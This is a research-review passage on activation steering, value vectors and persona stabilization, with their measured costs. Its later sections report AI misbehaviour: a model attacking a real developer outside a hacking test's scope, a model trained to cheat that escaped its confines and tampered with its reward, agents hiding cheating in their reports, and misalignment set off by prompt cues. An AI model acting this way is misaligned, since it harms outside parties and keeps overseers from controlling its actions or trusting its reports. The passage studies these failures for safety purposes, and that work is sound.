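Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, favoured adding a vector during training partly because this preserved MMLU scores, while subtracting it at run time lowered them. Tang and colleagues checked whether adding the vector during training also preserved refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches either hallucination or flattery, adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They tested each model with harmful requests from the benchmarks HarmBench, StrongREJECT and XSTest.

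Coherence held steady, and MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of steering strengths. Tang and colleagues report a wider range for Llama 3.1 8B, 58.0% to 62.9%, but it most likely covers two series, since they trained each model on two datasets. If so, there must be a gap of at least 0.7 points between the series, because together they can cover only 4.2 of the 4.9 points. That gap would exist even at strength 0, so it comes from the training data and not from steering.

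The results for refusals varied much more. The table shows how often HarmBench's harmful requests succeeded. Without steering, the models expressed the trained trait 89% to 100% of the time.

| Trait in the training data | Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, strength 0 to strength 3 | Trait expression at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% to 22.0% | 94.6% |
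| Hallucination | Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% to 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% to 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Flattery | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% to 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Flattery | Qwen2.5 7B | 20% to 14% | 59.8% |
| Flattery | Qwen2.5 14B | 48% to 48% | 76.4% |

Steering against hallucination cut the success of harmful requests by 39 to 85 points, but it cut hallucination by 30 points at most. Most of the gain in refusals came at steering strengths up to 1.25, where every model still hallucinated more than 96% of the time. Tang and colleagues suggest that the vector is partly entangled with refusal. One possible reason is that a model trained to invent facts learns to answer when it should decline. If the vector already supplies that tendency during training, the weights need to change less to produce it. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

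The training data itself had a large effect on safety. Without steering, Qwen2.5 7B complied with 72% of the harmful requests after training on the hallucination data and 20% after training on the flattery data, although its MMLU score was between 69.6% and 70.3% in both cases. Much of steering's effect may therefore have come from undoing damage caused by the hallucination data. Tang and colleagues did not run the safety tests on the original models, so their results can't show whether the steered models were safer or less safe than the originals.

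The benchmarks gave mixed results for flattery. In Qwen2.5 14B, the HarmBench result didn't change and the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, but compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues describe the shifts for flattery as modest, but that 17-point rise would matter a great deal in a product. Every figure comes from a single training run. The falls for hallucination are unlikely to be due to chance because they are large and appear in all three models, but Llama's rise from 8.2% to 11.9% could easily be noise.

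These costs come on top of the harmless habits and new facts that preventative steering also keeps a model from learning.

### What honesty steering costs

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* measures a value edit in more detail. The researchers built an honesty vector from 50 scenarios in which the model had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. The system prompts for the honest and dishonest replies were identical except for a closing instruction to tell the truth or deflect, so the two sets of replies should differ in little besides honesty.

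They trained a probe on these replies and used its cut-off, $m$, to decide when to intervene. If a token's projection $\rho$ onto the honesty direction $v$ is at or above $m$, the model's activation stays as it is. Below $m$, the researchers tried two rules. The target rule moves the projection to a fixed value $s$ on the honest side:

$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,v$$

The mirror rule reflects it across the cut-off:

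$$h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the mirror rule moves a token as far above the cut-off as it started below. If the cut-off is 4.7 and the target is 7.2, both the mirror rule and the target rule move a clearly dishonest token from 2.2 to 7.2. The target rule also moves a borderline token from 4.6 to 7.2, but the mirror rule moves it only to 4.8. Activation capping with a minimum of 4.7 would raise both tokens to 4.7.

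The main test used a system prompt that told Llama 3.3 70B to be dishonest. The researchers compared the two rules with ordinary steering, which pushes every token by the same amount. With an honest prompt and no steering, the model scored 93 for honesty.

| Steering on Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty, 0 to 100 | Coherence, 0 to 100 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 94 | 82.2 |
| Every token | 75 | 89 | about 69 |
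| Target rule | 77 | 87 | 65.8 |
| Mirror rule | 62 | 89 | 78.9 |

The losses in coherence are small partly because the researchers looked for settings that kept at least 90% of the normal score. The MMLU scores are more informative. The target rule made the model most honest but lowered its MMLU score by 16 points. With the mirror rule, the model was somewhat less honest than with the target rule but lost about 3 points.

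On Llama, ordinary exam text tends to fall near or below the honesty cut-off even though it isn't dishonest. The target rule pushes all of that text to the target, which in this test was 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest reply, while the mirror rule barely moves text that is just below the cut-off. On Qwen3.6 27B, the target rule lowered the score by only about 0.6 points. The loss in capability depends heavily on where normal text falls relative to the cut-off, as it does when the English cap is applied to other languages.

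The researchers had Llama play Among Us, a game in which impostors must lie to their crewmates. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the mirror rule. The mirror rule's result is clearer evidence of honesty's effect, because the target rule had lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points and its impostors may also have played worse. The researchers attribute both gains to honesty alone, on the grounds that neither rule measurably harmed the model's abilities.

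### A partial repair

Honesty steering only partly repaired the Llama model that had become misaligned after training on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to 24.2% with the target rule and 20.8% with the mirror rule. The model's average alignment score rose from 45.2 to about 61, still far below the original model's 98.7. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, its score rose from 46.2% to 79.4% with the target rule and 74.6% with the mirror rule, above the original model's 56.3%. Since honesty had already recovered completely, steering harder toward honesty would probably not fix the remaining misalignment.

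A vector from the original model worked on the misaligned one, but this doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the training had not rotated the honesty direction. Even if that direction had rotated as far as the truth direction that Sturgeon and colleagues measured, a strong enough push along the old direction could compensate, with side effects that an honesty test might not detect.

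### Several vectors at once

People editing values will usually want to change more than one, but Jin and colleagues found this difficult to do. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, measured the difficulty with 36 vectors for writing styles, such as a formal tone or rhyme. Styles matter less than values, but they are easier to judge and the vector arithmetic is the same.

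Applying two style vectors at once weakened each style by an average of 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the method, compared with applying its vector alone. Methods that kept each vector's individually tuned strength often produced incoherent text, with coherence scores between 37 and 65. Scaling the vectors to equal length and averaging them kept coherence between 76 and 97, but one style tended to dominate. With four vectors, most methods produced little or none of the requested styles.

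Geometry accounts for much of this. Adding $n$ perpendicular vectors of length 1, each at strength $\alpha$, gives a total push of length $\alpha\sqrt{n}$, so four vectors push the model twice as far as one. Averaging them shrinks the total to $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, but each style then gets only $\alpha/n$, which for four vectors is a quarter of its original strength. Subbiah and colleagues found that coherence rose as they averaged more vectors, as expected from the smaller total push.

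Persona stabilization largely avoids the problem because the Assistant Axis is one direction that represents many traits together, but a developer can't choose which traits it includes.

### Some traits barely move

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested which traits steering can strengthen. They call a trait natural if the model scores at least 70 out of 100 for it without steering and gains no more than 10 points with it. A steerable trait starts lower and gains at least 10 points, and an intractable trait starts low and stays low. In Qwen3 8B, 28 of 53 traits were steerable, 24 natural and one intractable. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 18 of 52 were steerable, 29 natural and five intractable. gpt-oss-20b was also the judge, which may have biased the scores for its own replies.

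All nine traits for agents, including being ethical and collaborative, were natural in both models. This is partly a limit of the scale, because a trait that already scores 95 can't gain 10 points. Still, it suggests that a vector for a good trait adds little while the Assistant is behaving normally, and becomes useful when a prompt or a long conversation has suppressed the trait. Steering had its largest effects on exaggerated or undesirable styles. Qwen's five most steerable traits included hallucination and enmeshment, which is a loss of boundaries between clinician and patient. Enmeshment seems much like an assistant promising a lonely user that it will be with them forever.

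Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen towards all 171 pairs of 19 general traits at full strength. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both fell by more than 20 points in the other 40. All 40 failures combined two steerable traits. Two edits are therefore less likely to fail together when one adds a value the Assistant already shows than when both add traits it normally lacks.

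### Comparing the costs

The cap has the best record on general ability, but its side effects have been tested little. Lu and colleagues tested it on harmful requests, where it was meant to change the model's behavior, so their test can't show whether it also makes the model refuse harmless requests. Most studies of value vectors have a similar gap. In the table, a dash means the study's figures don't isolate that effect. The last column marks which rows share models and tests, and differences between other rows may come from the measurements.

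| Intervention | General ability | Coherence | Other safety behaviour | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation capping (Lu and colleagues) | No loss on four tests at the best settings | — | — | No other row |
| Preventative steering against hallucination (Tang and colleagues) | MMLU moved by at most 2.1 points | Steady | Harmful requests succeeded 39 to 85 points less often | Steering against flattery |
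| Preventative steering against flattery (Tang and colleagues) | MMLU moved by at most 2.1 points | Steady | Tests disagreed; compliance rose 17 points on one of them | Steering against hallucination |
| Honesty steering, target rule | MMLU fell 16 points on Llama, about 0.6 on Qwen | Fell from 94 to 87 on Llama | — | Mirror rule |
| Honesty steering, mirror rule | MMLU fell about 3 points on Llama, at most 2.5 on Qwen | Fell from 94 to 89 on Llama | — | Target rule |
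| ConVA with its gate (Jin and colleagues) | Fell 2 points on four MMLU subjects | At least 97% of answers fluent | — | No other row |
| Two style vectors at once (Subbiah and colleagues) | — | 37 to 97 out of 100, depending on the method | — | No other row |

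## Whether stabilizing the persona only moves the problem

Even a cap with no side effects would only keep the model in its Assistant persona, and that may not be enough. The Assistant's own values could be bad. It could pass every test and then behave badly in an untested setting. It could also do harm during ordinary work without drifting from the persona, so a cap would have nothing to correct. In each case stabilization would have moved the problem, but the evidence and possible replies differ from case to case.

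### A stable character with bad values

Suppose a developer accidentally trained the Assistant to keep people talking for as long as possible. A perfectly stable Assistant would then encourage a lonely user to depend on it, and capping activations along the Assistant Axis would make it harder for the model to do anything else. Its position on the axis would still look normal, because the axis measures resemblance to the Assistant rather than good values. The angel and demon roles, for example, are about equally far from the Assistant.

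People who favour stabilization can accept this. They can reply that building a good character and keeping the model in it are separate tasks, and that developers have to do both. Let $s$ be the share of replies that the model gives as the Assistant, $a$ the harmful share of those replies, and $o$ the harmful share of all its other replies. The overall rate of harm is

$$H = s\,a + (1 - s)\,o$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is in character for 95% of its replies, and that 1% of those replies and 20% of the others are harmful. Then $H$ is 1.95%. Making the character perfectly stable would lower $H$ to 1%, and so would giving the Assistant perfect values without making it more stable, so either change alone would leave about half of the harmful replies.

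Under the formula, raising $s$ reduces harm only if $a$ is smaller than $o$, meaning that the Assistant is safer than whatever would replace it. If $a$ is larger, stabilization backfires. Lu and colleagues found that the Assistant was much safer when users asked for something harmful, but the gap may be smaller or even reversed for other kinds of tasks.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, is one example of how a developer specifies the character. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means that models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. Models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people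 value. OpenAI's stated reason for the change, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

The isolated user from the start of this report would test that judgment. The user said they wanted to cut everyone off, but they probably also valued things they would have lost by doing so. A cap can make the model's answer more consistent from one turn to the next, but it can't determine whether the model should serve that wish or the user's other values.

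OpenAI also retired much of the document's detailed guidance on style, although style accounts for much of the drift that Ding and colleagues measure. A written description doesn't by itself give a model values, and OpenAI is still exploring training methods meant to teach its models why the principles matter.

Deliberately moving the problem may be useful, because a developer can thoroughly test one character but not hundreds. If stabilization leaves only the Assistant to worry about, the remaining problem is smaller and easier to inspect. However, this argument assumes that testing the Assistant reveals how it will behave outside the tests, and recent work on fine-tuning gives good reason to doubt that.

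### Good behaviour that depends on the prompt

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Most were ordinary, but every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a set of standard open-ended questions and did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. The researchers then rewrote the questions to mention fish or the sea. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip.

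They call this conditional misalignment, meaning emergent misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training context. The effect was much larger with the insecure code from the original work on emergent misalignment, which they mixed with examples of a helpful and harmless assistant. With 20% insecure code, misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. The rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2% when the researchers added a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, even though nothing in that prompt concerned security or harm.

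A developer who read 100 of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions would probably not find a bad one. Nor could the developer tell from those answers how much of the training data was bad. Misalignment on the standard questions stayed within the same limits of 0.4% and 2.1% for mixes with up to 90% insecure code, while the rates under the coding prompt reached 25.0% and 43.3% at 90%. Some misalignment still appeared under that prompt when only 5% of the data was insecure code. This matters because bad examples that slip into a company's training data will usually be a small part of it.

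Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. Afterwards, the models could pass the standard evaluation but were still misaligned when a prompt contained cues related to code. Tagade and colleagues had found that training on ordinary good examples restored a misaligned model's scores, but a developer who repairs a model this way should also test it with prompts that resemble the bad data.

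The results also qualify one of the original findings on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had reported that training on insecure code did not cause broader misalignment when the users in the training examples asked for such code, for instance for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on those examples did give misaligned answers when the evaluation questions mentioned an educational purpose.

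Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness. It prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but the model still became misaligned when given the inoculation prompt, innocent prompts of a similar form, or even prompts with the opposite meaning. The model had apparently learned to associate bad behaviour with a kind of prompt, not only with an explicit request for it. The misalignment was weaker when the training replies came from the model itself or included written reasoning, but it didn't disappear.

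These remedies are still worth using, since they usually removed misalignment when no cue was present and made it less common when one was. But a developer who finds no misalignment in an evaluation without the cue might wrongly conclude that the persona is aligned.

There may be more than one Assistant to stabilize. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", so that a seemingly trivial detail of a prompt can bring out a completely different character. Marks and colleagues described a similar mechanism, a router, which is a learned rule that selects a character to suit the situation. If a model has such a router, keeping its persona stable within each conversation would not guarantee that the same Assistant appears in the next.

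### Does steering during training leave triggers too?

Dubiński and colleagues did not test preventative steering, so their results don't establish whether it would also leave misalignment that appears only in response to a cue. There is some reason to expect it to do better, since it doesn't add potential trigger words to the training prompts. But the fish recipes had no special prompts either, and their subject became the trigger. The same could happen with other bad data, since all data has a subject.

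*Inoculation Adapters* did include preventative steering in a wider comparison. An inoculation adapter is a small set of extra weights. The researchers first train it on data that shows only the unwanted trait, then attach it to the model and freeze it while they train a second adapter on the real data. After training, they discard the first adapter and keep the second. The reasoning is the same as for preventative steering.

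In each of nine experiments, the training data showed one trait the researchers wanted and one they didn't. In one, they translated reckless advice about extreme sports into French and trained Qwen2.5 7B on it. They wanted the model to learn to speak French without becoming broadly misaligned.

Among the older methods, preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered the best trade-offs, on average, between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. The basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than either method. Another version adds a gate that learns when to weaken the frozen adapter. It kept about as much of the wanted trait as steering did and suppressed more of the unwanted one. These averages have wide uncertainty, so the advantage may not carry over to other data.

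Adapters had a clearer advantage with traits that a prompt can't bring out, such as hate speech in a model that refuses to produce it. In three experiments of this kind, all the adapter variants worked well, preventative steering worked in two, and inoculation prompting was among the least effective methods. One of the three experiments trained a model only on French written in a cipher. With an adapter, the model learned to speak plain French without reliably learning the cipher.

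The researchers also looked for unexpected triggers, meaning prompts that bring the unwanted trait back. After inoculation prompting, these included prompts that negated the original prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. The basic adapter left fewer triggers, and they were much weaker. The gated variant left slightly more, and a variant that also gates the weights the developer keeps left several. Among these adapters, the versions that preserved more of the useful training also left more triggers.

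Preventative steering itself shows at least a hint of the same problem, since Grant and colleagues found that the cruelty it failed to prevent depended partly on the system prompt. A fairly simple, direct test would be to apply preventative steering to the mix of insecure code and harmless conversations, then ask the standard questions with and without the coding prompt.

Activation capping might help where training methods fail, because it responds to the model's internal state and developers don't have to predict which prompts will cause trouble. It would work if the conditional character is far from the Assistant along the axis. But the character in these experiments appears when a prompt asks for formatted code, and Lu and colleagues' models stayed closest to the Assistant in coding conversations. A character that writes like a competent programmer while wishing people harm might stay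 above the minimum, where capping wouldn't affect it. Dubiński and colleagues also found conditional misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, so researchers could measure where its misaligned character falls on the axis.

### Harm in the course of ordinary work

A hidden trigger at least implies that the model has switched to another character. It would be worse for the strategy of stabilizing the persona if the usual Assistant did serious harm during normal work, as may have happened in an incident in July 2026.

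The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could hack. It had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and while trying, it attempted to attack a real software developer unconnected to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) records no real-world harm but treats the incident as serious. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs.

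To find out why it happened, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the worst run in a simulation. The model relied on a summary of earlier work, which they edited to make it clearer that the developer was a real person outside the test. They let the model carry on with its task in some replays and asked it about the situation in others.

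After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually stated, when asked, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even after 16 edits, it continued the attack or prepared to continue it in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25. Five of the six other models the researchers tested also often attacked in situations where the models stated, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

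A supporter of the persona account could say that the question brought out the conscientious Assistant and the long task brought out a different character. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a plainer explanation, that the model's alignment training may have generalized less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. The two accounts could be hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, but they imply different activations inside the model, since a change of character should move these away from their usual position.

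It isn't clear whether Mythos 5 had drifted in that sense. Järviniemi and colleagues studied its actions, written reasoning and answers to questions, but did not measure persona drift. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, one of which also involved Mythos 5 attacking real systems during a test. That assessment examined activations using one tool that describes them in sentences and another that compares them with the activations that usually precede a given word. The results weakly suggested that the model's statements didn't always match its internal state, but neither tool measures distance from the Assistant.

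The model changed in some way during the incident that Anthropic studied. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to about 88% of its answers. Later in the run the figure fell to between 5% and 25%, and for a while it was close to zero. It recovered to about 30% after the software summarized the conversation a second time.

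Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The researchers call this a momentum effect. It looks more like drift than anything Lu and colleagues saw in coding conversations, but the drift was in the model's judgment about one question, which may have nothing to do with the Assistant Axis.

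Anthropic could probably settle the matter, since it has the model and the transcripts. It would extract the axis for Mythos 5, measure the model's position on it at each step, and compare the runs that went wrong with those that stayed within bounds. If the position fell before the harmful actions, the next step would be to replay those runs with a cap. If it stayed where it normally is during technical work, then the model took those actions while in the Assistant persona, and keeping it in character would not have prevented them.

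### What training may have put into the working Assistant

There is already some evidence that this kind of recklessness comes from training on tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model in 80 real training environments where it could cheat. The model became strongly motivated to get high scores and would do harmful things to get them. In simulated security tests it broke out of its confines and attacked other systems, and it tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much.

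Anthropic suspects that flaws of this kind in its regular training contributed to the incidents, though it hasn't found a single cause. The pattern also appears outside hacking tests. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents commonly cheating on very difficult tasks during long runs and not making this clear in their reports.

If training has made the Assistant reckless in ordinary work, the objection about such work is a special case of the objection about bad values. The remedy is to change the character by fixing the training environments or adding better ones. Anthropic reports that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a new test. A cap would be useful only once the character has improved, to protect it.

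Anthropic's newer models behave better in UK AISI's tests. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack someone outside its task, and counted how often each model tried to deliver the attack. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's models got worse with each release, from none for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. But in 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its reasoning included a statement that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real environment.

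The improvement in Claude models is hard to interpret because the newer ones also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. If the newer models behave well because they recognize a test, their good behaviour is conditional too, and a developer who relies on the test will make the same mistake as one who asks only the standard questions after fine-tuning on insecure code.

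Anthropic's earlier experience shows how easily that can happen. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5's behaviour seemed roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8, which attempted to deliver an attack in 8% of UK AISI's simulated runs. Although both models came from the same developer, one attempted to deliver an attack more than seven times as often as the other.

### Which value would an editor have changed?

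Editing value concepts doesn't require the Assistant to be good, but it moves the difficulty to choosing the right concept and finding it inside the model. It was already hard to say what concern for a lonely user refers to. Choosing a concept for the security incidents is harder, because more than one value could have been missing.

Concern for other people is the obvious candidate for a value edit. Mythos 5 could clearly represent the harm, since it described it when asked, but that knowledge doesn't seem to have influenced its actions. A value edit is supposed to supply that influence. However, the model also kept asserting that the person it was attacking was simulated, and a model that cares a great deal about people could still attack something it believes is a simulation.

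One of Anthropic's replays supports that reading. When the model read a single unambiguous line saying that the system was live on the public internet, it always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This suggests that it had some concern for real targets but had reasoned badly about what was real. UK AISI's replays suggest the opposite, because the model sometimes went ahead after reading both that the developer was real and that it must not attack. The two incidents differ in many ways, so both readings could be right.

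If the reasoning was at fault, the value to strengthen would be something like fairness towards evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the developer was real, and every one favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated the developer's use of AI coding tools as a sign of a planted target, though plenty of real programmers use them. In the incident Anthropic studied, the model clearly labelled its observations as evidence of the real internet in about 1% of its steps, but fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time, judged 79% of them to come from real systems.

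An honesty vector might not help with this. The one tested on Llama came from scenarios in which a model either admits a mistake to a user or hides it. Being honest with someone else is related to weighing evidence fairly when the answer is inconvenient, but a model could easily have separate directions for them. Anthropic found no evidence in Mythos 5's reasoning that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

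Claude Opus 4.7 would have needed a different edit, one that made it check whether an attack was authorized. In one incident that Anthropic assessed, it correctly recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Since it already responded to authorization, strengthening that value might have added little. The two cases would look much the same in a list that showed only what the models did.

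Hidden triggers are also a problem for value editing. A vector applied at every token doesn't depend on the wording of a prompt, which is an advantage over inoculation prompting. However, a developer would normally extract and test the vector under ordinary prompts, when a conditionally misaligned model is behaving well. The vector might have a different effect once a cue brings out the misaligned character, just as preference probes barely transferred between Qwen's default Assistant and its sadistic version.

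A vector or a cap acts at every token, so it could also help with momentum. It would still be acting many hours into a task, whereas the reminder in Anthropic's experiment lost much of its effect within three turns. UK AISI's replays would be a good place to try both. Researchers would have to count attacks and ignore the model's answers about whether attacking was wrong, because Mythos 5 gave the right answers while it kept attacking.
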